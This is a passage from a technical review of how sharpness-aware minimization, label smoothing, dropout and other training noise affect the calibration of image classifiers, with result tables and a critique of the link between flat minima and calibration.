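With $\rho = 0.05$, a gradient of length 2 and $p = 0.95$, the exponential factor is $e^{-0.05} = 0.951$. The shifted probability is then at most 0.904, and $\lambda$ is at least $0.096/0.05$, or about 1.9.

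### Where the argument falls short

The curvature assumption seems reasonable for small shifts. In the example, it only requires every eigenvalue to stay above −40. It becomes stricter as the gradient shrinks during training, but Tan and colleagues found that it held with a fixed $\rho$ for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. They note that a large $\rho$ could easily violate it.

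The bound itself is much weaker than it looks. If the shifted probability in the example is exactly 0.904, the three terms on the right are

$$0.051 - 0.382 + 0.317 = -0.014$$

SAM's actual loss is 0.101, and cross-entropy loss is never negative, so the bound is uninformative here. In general, the two entropy terms sum to at most zero, so the inequality is never stronger than the fact that the shift raises the loss. It would hold for any shift that makes the true class less likely. Lowering SAM's loss also doesn't necessarily lower a loose lower bound on it.

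A simple model gives the opposite result. Suppose only the last layer of a two-class network is trained, on one image with features of length 10. A weight shift of length 0.05 lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference is 3, the shift lowers the probability of the true class from 0.953 to 0.924. The gradient is proportional to one minus this probability, so SAM's update is $0.076/0.047 = 1.6$ times as large as SGD's, and it raises confidence. This ratio is exactly $\lambda$, the coefficient that is supposed to measure SAM's reward for entropy, so in this model $\lambda$ measures how much faster SAM raises confidence than SGD does.

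Training uses batches, so the theory replaces $p$ with the geometric mean of the true-class probabilities. The shift lowers that mean but can raise the probability for individual images whose gradients point in a different direction. The entropy of the mean can also be misleading. Two images with probabilities 0.99 and 0.25 have a geometric mean of about 0.50, where binary entropy is highest, even though the network is almost certain about one of them.

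In experiments, predictions become less extreme as $\rho$ grows. Conflicts between images or changes to the features may cause this, but the bound does not describe either.

### SAM on ImageNet

Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with SGD for 100 epochs and two small Vision Transformers with AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 300. They held out a fifth of the validation images to fit the temperature and decide when to stop training. They also measured ECE without temperature scaling on three kinds of corrupted image, averaging over five levels of severity. CSAM is their variant of SAM.

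| Network and training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling | ECE, motion blur | ECE, defocus blur | ECE, impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD | 77.0% | 0.0339 | 0.0180 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| ResNet-50, SAM | 77.3% | 0.0152 | 0.0154 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, CSAM | 78.0% | 0.0118 | 0.0109 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| ViT-S/32, AdamW | 65.0% | 0.0911 | 0.0263 | 0.147 | 0.123 | 0.196 |
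| ViT-S/32, SAM | 69.2% | 0.0304 | 0.0118 | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| ViT-S/32, CSAM | 70.0% | 0.0288 | 0.0092 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| ViT-S/16, AdamW | 71.4% | 0.0972 | 0.0366 | 0.141 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| ViT-S/16, SAM | 75.4% | 0.0176 | 0.0166 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| ViT-S/16, CSAM | 75.9% | 0.0158 | 0.0134 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.048 |

SAM more than halved the ResNet-50's ECE, but temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, reduced SAM's advantage over SGD by about 86%, from 0.0187 to 0.0026. For the two transformers, scaling removed about three quarters of the advantage, and the SAM networks still had less than half the ECE of the ordinary ones. SAM also raised the transformers' accuracy by four percentage points, so the SAM and ordinary transformers differ in more than their average confidence.

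The improvement on corrupted images may matter more in practice, because temperature scaling fitted on clean images can fail on corrupted ones. Under impulse noise, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 25.0% with SGD and 27.9% with SAM. If both networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 42% and 35%. In that case, SAM reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy mostly by lowering confidence. Without results for the temperature-scaled networks on the same images, it is unclear how much of this reduction temperature scaling could match.

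Tan and colleagues also compared SAM with margin-based label smoothing, in a separate set of single runs with the ViT-S/32. On clean images, ECE was 0.116 with ordinary training, 0.022 with smoothing and 0.025 with SAM. SAM had a clear advantage over smoothing only on corrupted images. Across the three kinds of corruption, ECE ranged from 0.032 to 0.078 with SAM and from 0.086 to 0.126 with smoothing.

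### SAM on CIFAR

Tan and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet three times with each method. The comparison includes focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.

| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE | ECE after scaling | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.83% | 0.0236 | 0.0106 | 81.01% | 0.0395 | 0.0338 |
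| Focal loss | 95.91% | 0.0116 | 0.0101 | 80.55% | 0.0284 | 0.0275 |
| Bayesian SAM | 96.45% | 0.0182 | 0.0070 | 80.59% | 0.0827 | 0.0259 |
| SAM | 96.91% | 0.0086 | 0.0052 | 82.93% | 0.0211 | 0.0189 |
| CSAM | 96.97% | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 83.07% | 0.0193 | 0.0154 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removes nearly two thirds of SAM's advantage over ordinary training. The remaining ECE difference of 0.0054 is small but larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, most of the advantage remains because scaling barely helped the ordinary network. That result is not typical of CIFAR-100. For a less accurate network on the same images, scaling reduced ECE from 0.131 to 0.016 with SGD and from 0.016 to 0.014 with SAM.

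SAM can therefore change more than the scale of the logits, though how much more varies between networks. It still outperforms SGD when predictions come from Monte Carlo dropout or several separately trained networks.

Bayesian SAM did worse than plain SAM, and its ECE on CIFAR-100 was twice that of ordinary training. Tan and colleagues suspect that its extra settings make it hard to tune. Any benefit may also depend on averaging predictions over many sets of weights, as it does for IVON.

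### CSAM and the strength of the shift

CSAM changes only the loss in the second part of each step. When the shifted network gives the true class a probability $\tilde p$ above one half, CSAM multiplies the loss by $(1+\tilde p)^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\tilde p = 0.9$, the factor is 0.53. Images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have less influence on the weights. The loss still reaches its minimum only at $\tilde p = 1$, so CSAM slows the growth of confidence but, unlike label smoothing, doesn't set a target below 1.

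CSAM had a lower ECE than SAM in every row of both tables, also after scaling, but the differences after scaling were at most 0.0045. Some of the gain before scaling comes from having a second setting to tune. The ECE of a ResNet-56 depended strongly on both settings:

| Pictures and radius | $\gamma = 0$ (SAM) | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1.5$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
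| CIFAR-10, $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100, $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-100, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

Raising $\rho$ can substitute for raising $\gamma$, and vice versa, but on CIFAR-10 raising both too far increases the ECE again. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point on each dataset. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.2. Predictions kept becoming less extreme, while ECE fell and then rose, with a sudden jump for the smaller of two networks. This resembles label smoothing, where the best strength depends on how overconfident the network is initially. A low ECE with SAM depends partly on choosing $\rho$ well, as temperature scaling depends on choosing the temperature well.

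### Calibration and curvature in the same networks

For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, Tan and colleagues measured the top eigenvalue of the Hessian alongside ECE:

| Training | ECE | Top Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.130 | 632 |
| Label smoothing | 0.023 | 584 |
| Focal loss | 0.019 | 497 |
| SAM | 0.013 | 178 |
| CSAM | 0.011 | 148 |

The methods fall in the same order in both columns, and they conclude that flatter networks are better calibrated. But the sizes of the changes are evidence against a close link. Label smoothing removed 82% of the calibration error while the eigenvalue fell by 8%, less than the variation between SGD runs, so most of the improvement in calibration is possible with hardly any flattening. Going from focal loss to SAM cut the eigenvalue by nearly two thirds but lowered ECE by only 0.006.

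These figures also describe only the end of training, whereas Morosini and colleagues followed both quantities throughout. SAM does not always flatten the loss, since some of the SAM runs discussed below end with higher sharpness than ordinary training does.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

SAM also improves how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, which selective classification requires and ECE doesn't measure. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measures this ranking as the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

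Methods that improved calibration often lowered this score. Label smoothing reduced it from 90.8% to 81.9% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and also hurt selective classification on ImageNet. Such methods reduce confidence on nearly all images, including those the network gets right, so the confidences of correct and incorrect predictions overlap more. Temperature scaling made almost no difference, because it cannot change how images rank by confidence when there are two classes and usually changes it only slightly when there are more.

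Zhu and colleagues then tried SAM and stochastic weight averaging, which uses the average of the weights from many points late in training and also tends to find flat minima. They tested each method alone and both together:

| Training | Ranking score, ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ECE | NLL | Ranking score, Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.041 | 0.288 | 87.8% | 0.072 | 0.843 |
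| SAM | 93.7% | 0.019 | 0.176 | 88.8% | 0.050 | 0.715 |
| Weight averaging | 93.7% | 0.013 | 0.183 | 89.2% | 0.076 | 0.729 |
| Both | 93.8% | 0.005 | 0.168 | 89.5% | 0.061 | 0.683 |

SAM and weight averaging each improved the ranking in all eight combinations of four networks and two datasets, but they did not always improve calibration. Weight averaging slightly raised the Wide ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100. SAM raised the ECE of ConvMixer, another convolutional network, from 0.074 to 0.080, although this increase is within the variation between runs. The ranking and the NLL still improved in both cases, so a network can become better at separating right from wrong answers while its confidence remains miscalibrated.

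The combination also improved the ResNet-110's score on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 79.5% to 84.7%. In ordinary training, the score peaks and then falls late on while accuracy is still rising, and the combination largely prevented this.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the benefit to larger margins. At a flat minimum, a shift in the weights rarely turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, which suggests that correct predictions have large margins. They conjecture that this also widens the gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions. However, larger margins do not guarantee a better ranking of predictions by confidence. Doubling all logits doubles every margin and can flatten the loss, but in a two-class network it leaves the ranking unchanged. Their results show that two methods designed to find flat minima improve the ranking, but not that flatness causes the improvement.

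### When low sharpness is not the reason

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested that kind of inference for accuracy, using two-layer networks small enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks learn from $n$ examples under squared error, and sharpness means the trace of the Hessian. SAM used one example per step, a version that earlier theory links to a low trace. The outcome depended on small details of the network:

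| Two-layer rectifier network | Do all of the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a unit's input. It lets a network memorize training examples by giving each one its own hidden unit, which stays at zero for every other input. With 30 input numbers and 100 examples, such a network is right on those 100 inputs and fails on the other billion or so.

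Yet no solution that fits the training data is flatter than the memorizing network. At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. With 30 inputs and a bias, the trace is at least $4\sqrt{31}$, or about 22.3, by Wen and colleagues' argument. The memorizing network reaches this minimum, as does a network with four active units that computes the right answer for every input, so sharpness cannot distinguish between them. In the experiment, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse, and its test accuracy began to fall after 4,000 epochs.

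Simplified layer normalization divides each example's hidden activations by their norm. Some of the flattest solutions memorize the training data here too, but SAM found one that generalizes almost perfectly. Since larger weights can lower the trace of the Hessian in such a network without changing its outputs, Wen and colleagues repeated the run with a limit on the size of the first layer's weights, with the same result. Low sharpness can't explain why SAM reached a solution that generalizes rather than an equally flat one that memorizes, so some other property of the algorithm must matter.

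The experiments use tiny networks on an artificial task and measure accuracy, not calibration. Wen and colleagues also assume that SAM reaches the lowest possible sharpness. Theory doesn't guarantee this, although SAM came close wherever they could calculate the minimum. Even so, the layer-normalization case is a counterexample to the common inference that an improvement under SAM, whether in accuracy or calibration, is in itself evidence that flatness caused it.

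## Seven kinds of training noise compared under one tuning budget

Most of the results so far compare one method with ordinary training, and each study uses its own networks and amount of tuning, so we can't rank the methods by comparing figures across studies. Ferianc and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024) trained the same image classifiers with twelve forms of noise and gave each form the same number of tuning attempts. They did not include SAM.

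### The design

The twelve forms enter training at seven places:

- **Inputs:** random crops and flips, Gaussian noise on the pixels, AugMix (a sequence of image-processing operations) and ODS (changes to a picture chosen to vary the network's output).
- **Inputs and targets together:** MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion.
- **Targets:** label smoothing.
- **Activations:** dropout and Gaussian noise.
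- **Weights:** Gaussian noise and DropConnect.
- **Gradients:** Gaussian noise that fades during training.
- **Model:** shrinking and perturbing the weights every few epochs, except in the last quarter of training.

Ferianc and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 150 units on SVHN, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They first tuned the learning rate and weight decay without noise, then fixed both and ran 50 trials for each form of noise, using a search algorithm that abandons unpromising trials early. Each trial set the strength of the noise and the probability of applying it to each batch. They selected the settings with the lowest NLL on a held-out tenth of the training images. They then retrained with each selected setting on three random seeds, switched the noise off for testing, and computed ECE with 10 bins.

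### Error and calibration on ordinary images

These are the average test results for the noises covered in earlier sections:

| Training | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 12.0% | 0.040 | 0.42 | 44.7% | 0.058 | 1.85 |
| Label smoothing | 11.9% | 0.051 | 0.46 | 42.5% | 0.216 | 2.18 |
| Dropout | 8.9% | 0.045 | 0.33 | 41.5% | 0.055 | 1.71 |
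| Gradient noise | 16.4% | 0.060 | 0.56 | 45.3% | 0.055 | 1.86 |
| Gaussian weight noise | 10.5% | 0.065 | 0.44 | 43.0% | 0.060 | 1.79 |
| DropConnect | 12.2% | 0.049 | 0.43 | 42.1% | 0.058 | 1.73 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 10.7% | 0.044 | 0.37 | 35.9% | 0.091 | 1.60 |

Most of the noises reduced the error. Dropout reduced it on all four image sets, with the largest drop on TinyImageNet, from 54.2% to 43.3%. Gradient noise increased the error on all four.

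All six noises in the table raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10, and none lowered it on CIFAR-100 by more than the variation between runs. Gaussian weight noise, which in theory penalizes the trace of the Hessian, cut the classification error on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 percentage points but gave the worst ECE in the table for that dataset.

The plain networks for SVHN and TinyImageNet had far more calibration error, and some kinds of noise reduced it. On SVHN, dropout reduced the ECE from 0.131 to 0.053, label smoothing to 0.087 and shrink-and-perturb to 0.109. On TinyImageNet, dropout reduced it from 0.164 to 0.103 and shrink-and-perturb to 0.108, but label smoothing raised it to 0.295. Of the twelve forms of noise, only AugMix and random crops and flips lowered the ECE on every image set. AugMix reduced it to 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.049 on TinyImageNet.

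Ferianc and colleagues summarize their results by ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks relative to no noise. By this measure AugMix, crops and flips, and dropout did best on image classification, while label smoothing and MixUp improved accuracy but not calibration. Average ranks don't show the size of the differences, though. Label smoothing cut the error by about two percentage points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but made no clear difference on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

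### Dropout on top of data augmentation

The plain networks trained without random crops and flips, which most engineers use by default. The experiments on combined noises are therefore closer to normal practice. Ferianc and colleagues combined AugMix with crops and flips, then added dropout, and used the settings they had found for each noise separately:

| Pictures | Error, augmentation | Error, with dropout | ECE, augmentation | ECE, with dropout |
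|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 12.6% | 13.5% | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.7% | 24.9% | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| TinyImageNet | 37.2% | 37.4% | 0.040 | 0.131 |

Dropout no longer reduced the error on any of the four, and it worsened calibration on three. Its high rank in the main comparison may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a network that already trains on varied images.

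Tuning the noises jointly, again with 50 trials, did not restore dropout's advantage. On TinyImageNet, the jointly tuned combination had nearly the same error with and without dropout, but its ECE was 0.099 with dropout and 0.032 without it. Ferianc and colleagues suspect that three noises can interfere with one another and that tuning them together would take a much larger budget.

### Corrupted images and sketches

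They also tested every network on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. The methods' ranking by error hardly changed. Its average rank correlation with the ranking on ordinary images was 0.86, so about 93% of pairs of methods kept their order. The ranking by ECE changed more, with an average correlation of 0.50, so only 75% of pairs kept their order. The ECE correlation ranged from 1.00 on SVHN to 0.25 on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on TinyImageNet, where it was close to chance.

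For TinyImageNet there was a harder test as well, on black-and-white sketches of the same 200 classes:

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | ECE, corrupted | ECE, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 45.9% | 0.164 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | 0.295 | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 56.7% | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.347 |
| Gradient noise | 40.0% | 0.236 | 0.343 | 0.478 |
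| Shrink-and-perturb | 50.3% | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| AugMix | 57.5% | 0.049 | 0.158 | 0.201 |

Label smoothing had the highest ECE of all the methods on ordinary images and the lowest on sketches, even though the network got only 12% of the sketches right. This is probably because it was severely underconfident on ordinary images, with an average confidence of about 0.18 against an accuracy of 0.475. As the images get harder, accuracy falls towards that low confidence and the gap closes. Dropout shows the opposite pattern. Its accuracy on sketches was also 12%, but its average confidence on them must have been near 0.47.

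The network without noise was probably underconfident too. If it had been overconfident on ordinary images, its average confidence would have been about 0.62 on those and at most 0.34 on corrupted ones, so its confidence would have fallen more than its accuracy. That would be unusual, because overconfident networks usually stay too confident when images get harder.

A method's ECE on corrupted images depends heavily on whether its network was overconfident or underconfident on clean images. ECE on clean images doesn't show which, so an engineer who picks the method with the lowest clean-image ECE may well pick a poor one for corrupted images.

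### Why label smoothing did so badly

Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100, but in this comparison it raised the ECE from 0.058 to 0.216. Several features of the study's design could explain the difference.

The search seems to have failed for label smoothing. For every method, it could turn the noise off by setting the probability of applying it to zero, so a thorough search should never choose a setting with a clearly higher NLL than no noise. Yet the smoothed networks had a higher test NLL on three of the four image sets, by as much as 0.45 on TinyImageNet, where the NLL varied by only about 0.02 between runs. Gradient noise also gave a higher NLL than no noise, clearly so on three image sets. One possible cause is that the search stopped trials early, since the setting with the lowest NLL early in training may not have the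 lowest after 200 epochs.

The chosen smoothing was probably also too strong. *Impact of Noise on Calibration and Generalisation of Neural Networks* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper with nearly the same design, lists the settings that its search selected. On CIFAR-100, these were a strength of 0.18 applied to 96% of batches. The average strength over all batches was therefore 0.17, more than three times the 0.05 that Müller and colleagues used. The ECE rose from 0.169 to 0.288. Other comparisons avoid this problem by not tuning the strength. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), for example, fixes it at 0.05.

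The third likely reason is weight decay, which Guo and colleagues had linked to lower ECE. The workshop paper's search gave a weight decay of 0.029 for CIFAR-10, 0.0031 for CIFAR-100 and almost none (0.00000013) for SVHN. The strongest that Granziol used in the logistic regression on MNIST was 0.0005. If the later study's values were similar to the workshop paper's, its CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks had little overconfidence left for label smoothing to correct.

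An experiment in the later study supports this. Ferianc and colleagues reused the settings tuned for one image set or network on another, including the learning rate and weight decay, to judge by the changed results without noise:

| Pictures | Settings tuned for | ECE, no noise | ECE, smoothed | NLL, no noise | NLL, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
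| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.098 | 0.017 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | SVHN, fully connected | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.058 | 0.216 | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.128 | 0.215 | 1.88 | 2.16 |

With the settings from SVHN, the plain CIFAR-10 network was clearly overconfident, and its ECE doubled on corrupted images. Label smoothing cut its ECE on ordinary images by five sixths. With the settings from CIFAR-10, the plain CIFAR-100 network had an even higher ECE, and label smoothing raised it further. However, the plain network's ECE fell on corrupted images, which again suggests underconfidence. Whether label smoothing helps therefore seems to depend on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident without it.

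The result is therefore weak evidence against mild smoothing of an overconfident network, but it shows that tuning on validation NLL with a limited budget can leave a network far too uncertain.

### What the tuning favours

Ferianc and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay without noise, to imitate an engineer who adds noise to an existing setup. This favours the plain network. A noise that regularizes might work best with less weight decay, but the weight decay stayed fixed when noise was added. Each method's rank therefore reflects how well it works with one particular weight decay.

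NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so choosing by NLL can favour a method that improves one and worsens the other. On CIFAR-100, shrink-and-perturb had the lowest NLL in the main table because it cut the error by almost nine percentage points, even though the ECE rose from 0.058 to 0.091. An engineer would probably accept the higher ECE for that reduction in error, particularly as temperature scaling might remove the extra calibration error. The study reports no results after temperature scaling, so readers can't tell from its ECE rankings which networks only have logits at the wrong scale and which have calibration errors that rescaling wouldn't fix.

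The workshop paper shows how much a method's results can depend on tuning. Its tuned settings applied gradient noise to fewer than 1% of batches on SVHN and about 2% on CIFAR-100, and error and ECE stayed close to their values without noise. In the later study, gradient noise did clear harm. Dropout's results were more consistent. In both studies, it reduced error on all the image datasets they share but left the CIFAR-100 network worse calibrated on corrupted images than the plain network.

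### Landscapes of error and calibration

To see how training moves through weight space, Ferianc and colleagues drew two kinds of plot. The first follows a straight line between the weights at the start and the end of training:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{end}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{start}}$$

They computed error, NLL and ECE at 20 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the second kind of plot, they saved the weights after every epoch and found the first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions in which the saved weights varied most. They used these directions as the axes of a map and computed the same quantities at 100 points on it. Both kinds of plot use 1,000 test images, with and without corruption.

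On CIFAR-10, error changed more smoothly along the line than ECE or NLL. On the maps, the region of low error was wider than the region of low ECE or NLL, and the two regions did not line up. Dropout, DropConnect, MixUp and the image augmentations tended to smooth the path for error but rarely smoothed it for ECE. Label smoothing hardly changed the plots. Shrink-and-perturb produced a path with steps. Shrink-and-perturb and gradient noise both covered a wider area of the map.

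Some of the difference between error and ECE would appear with any kind of noise. An untrained network on CIFAR-10 is right about 10% of the time, and if its confidence is also near 10%, its ECE is near zero. Error therefore starts at its highest value, while ECE can start low, rise and fall again. Moving the weights in a direction that only rescales the logits changes ECE but not error, which by itself would make the region of low error wider than the region of low ECE.

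The plots are weak evidence of flatness in the sense used in earlier sections. They show error, NLL and ECE on test images, not the training loss, and Ferianc and colleagues computed no Hessian or other measure of sharpness. Each map covers only two of the roughly 11 million directions in a ResNet-18, chosen from the training run, so it may miss the sharpest ones. The axes also differ between methods, so a valley may look wider with dropout than without it only because the two maps show different directions.

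### Later comparisons

Later studies cover only parts of this comparison. The largest, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), covers 420 networks trained on eight tasks, with images that include mammograms, chest X-rays and wildlife camera photographs. The networks were tested on real changes, such as a different scanner or location, not artificial corruption. Of the noises above, the study includes only label smoothing, at a fixed strength of 0.05. It also covers focal loss and entropy regularization, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly.

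In networks trained from scratch and not corrected after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest ECE on the changed images in seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, it halved the ECE relative to ordinary training. Neither method did as well alone. The combination often worsened calibration on images like those used in training, especially in ensembles and in networks that started from large pretrained models. This would be expected if the combination mainly lowers confidence. The smoothed networks on TinyImageNet behaved similarly.

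Roschewitz and colleagues found that no training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy once they corrected the probabilities after training, by temperature scaling or one of several other methods. They advise skipping special training losses if such a correction will follow. Adding a few unrelated texture images to the usual held-out images when fitting the correction made single networks better calibrated on changed images, whatever loss they had trained with.

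*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, reports that MixUp improves both calibration and accuracy, but in the comparison by Ferianc and colleagues its effect on calibration depended on the dataset. MixUp cut the ECE on SVHN from 0.131 to 0.028 but made no difference on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the ECE averaged 0.054 with MixUp, against 0.040 without noise, and the MixUp results varied widely between runs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MixUp reduced the ECE from 0.164 to 0.073. Ni and colleagues note that strong mixing can make a network underconfident, which would fit these results.

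## Calibration and curvature measured throughout training

Most studies of flatness and calibration measure both only once, after training. Morosini and colleagues measured them repeatedly during training to see whether they rise and fall together.

The main experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with another 5,000 held out. Its small size made it practical to compute the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix often. These experiments used five optimizers: gradient descent on the full training set, SGD, AdamW, SAM and Muon, a newer method that evens out the strength of each update across directions. Each optimizer ran at four learning rates.

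The appendix reports similar results on CIFAR-100, also with a fully connected network. The only convolutional network, a ResNet-20, appears in a separate test of a new training loss, and its sharpness was not measured. The evidence linking calibration to sharpness therefore comes from one small architecture.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits how sharp the loss can get during training. Suppose the loss has curvature $a$ along one weight and the minimum is at zero. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$, so the weight approaches the minimum only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$, which is 200 when $\eta = 0.01$. With a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, so the weight changes sign at each step but gets closer to zero. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and the weight moves farther from zero at each step.

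*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, whose small network Morosini and colleagues copied, found that the top Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise to this limit and then hover at or just above it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. When the experimenters cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

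Keeping the eigenvalue below the limit is impractical for ordinary networks because it requires a very small learning rate. In a 19-layer convolutional network trained this way on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalue would rise from about 6 to 2,228, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a larger learning rate.

*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains why training doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. As the weights oscillate more widely across a valley in the loss, the gradient also pushes them along the valley towards lower curvature, much as gradient noise does. The paper assumes the earlier rise in sharpness without explaining its cause.

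*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that SGD becomes unstable when batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, exceeds a limit of about $2/\eta$. The sharpness of the full training loss can settle lower. In an experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) with a limit of 200, full-loss sharpness settled only slightly lower with batches of 100 images (near 200) than with full-batch training (near 208).

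Optimizers that rescale the gradient have different limits. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) computes an "effective sharpness" that accounts for the rescaling. For Adam at the usual momentum setting, this effective sharpness oscillates around $3.8/\eta$. Ordinary sharpness, which Morosini and colleagues track for every optimizer, is therefore less closely tied to the learning rate with AdamW and Muon than with gradient descent.

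### Correlations over a training run

Under cross-entropy, Morosini and colleagues found that training ECE and sharpness both start low, rise as training approaches the edge of stability, peak at about the same time and then fall. They computed the correlation between the two over each run. These are the averages over the four learning rates, with the standard deviation:

| Optimizer | Sharpness and training ECE | Sharpness and test ECE |
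|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| SGD | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| SAM | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| AdamW | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 ± 0.26 | −0.10 ± 0.28 |

A calibration measure that uses no bins gave nearly the same figures, so the choice of bins doesn't explain them. The correlation between curvature and calibration is even stronger on test images than on training images for three optimizers, including SGD. But it almost vanishes on test images for AdamW and Muon, so it doesn't hold in general.

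Within a run, two quantities that both start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, whatever makes each one rise. The correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the values, so it would be the same whether ECE peaked at 0.02 or at 0.2.

A side experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. Morosini and colleagues also trained the network with squared error, which teaches it to output 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other nine. They then applied softmax to the outputs, which turns a 1 and nine 0s into a confidence of only 0.23, so ECE climbs towards 0.77 as accuracy on the training images approaches 100%. Sharpness also rises and levels off, so the two correlate here as well. But squared error has constant curvature in the outputs, so the rise in sharpness can't come from the predicted probabilities.

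The softmax seems a more likely cause of the underconfidence than the squared error. Morosini and colleagues blame the squared error because, they say, it is not a proper scoring rule (a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones). But Berta and colleagues list the squared error of probabilities among the standard proper losses, and outputs of 1 and 0 would match the training labels perfectly if they were read directly as probabilities, without the softmax.

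### Flat minima or damped steps

Morosini and colleagues compared two possible causes of lower calibration error on the training images. The first is ending training in a flat minimum, which SAM is meant to achieve. The second is moving less in the steep directions at each step, even if the minimum is not flat. They tested the second with two optimizers.

Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix, splits it into perpendicular components and gives them all about the same strength. For example, components of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become about 1. Muon doesn't compute curvature, so it damps high-curvature directions only to the extent that the gradient is large in them.

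BulkSGD does use curvature. It finds the top few eigenvectors $q_1, \dots, q_k$ of the Hessian and removes them from the gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (q_i^\top g)\,q_i$$

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) switched trained networks to updates along the top directions alone, and training stopped making progress. With updates along only the remaining directions (BulkSGD), the loss fell as it did under SGD. When BulkSGD was used from the start, accuracy often matched or exceeded that of SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

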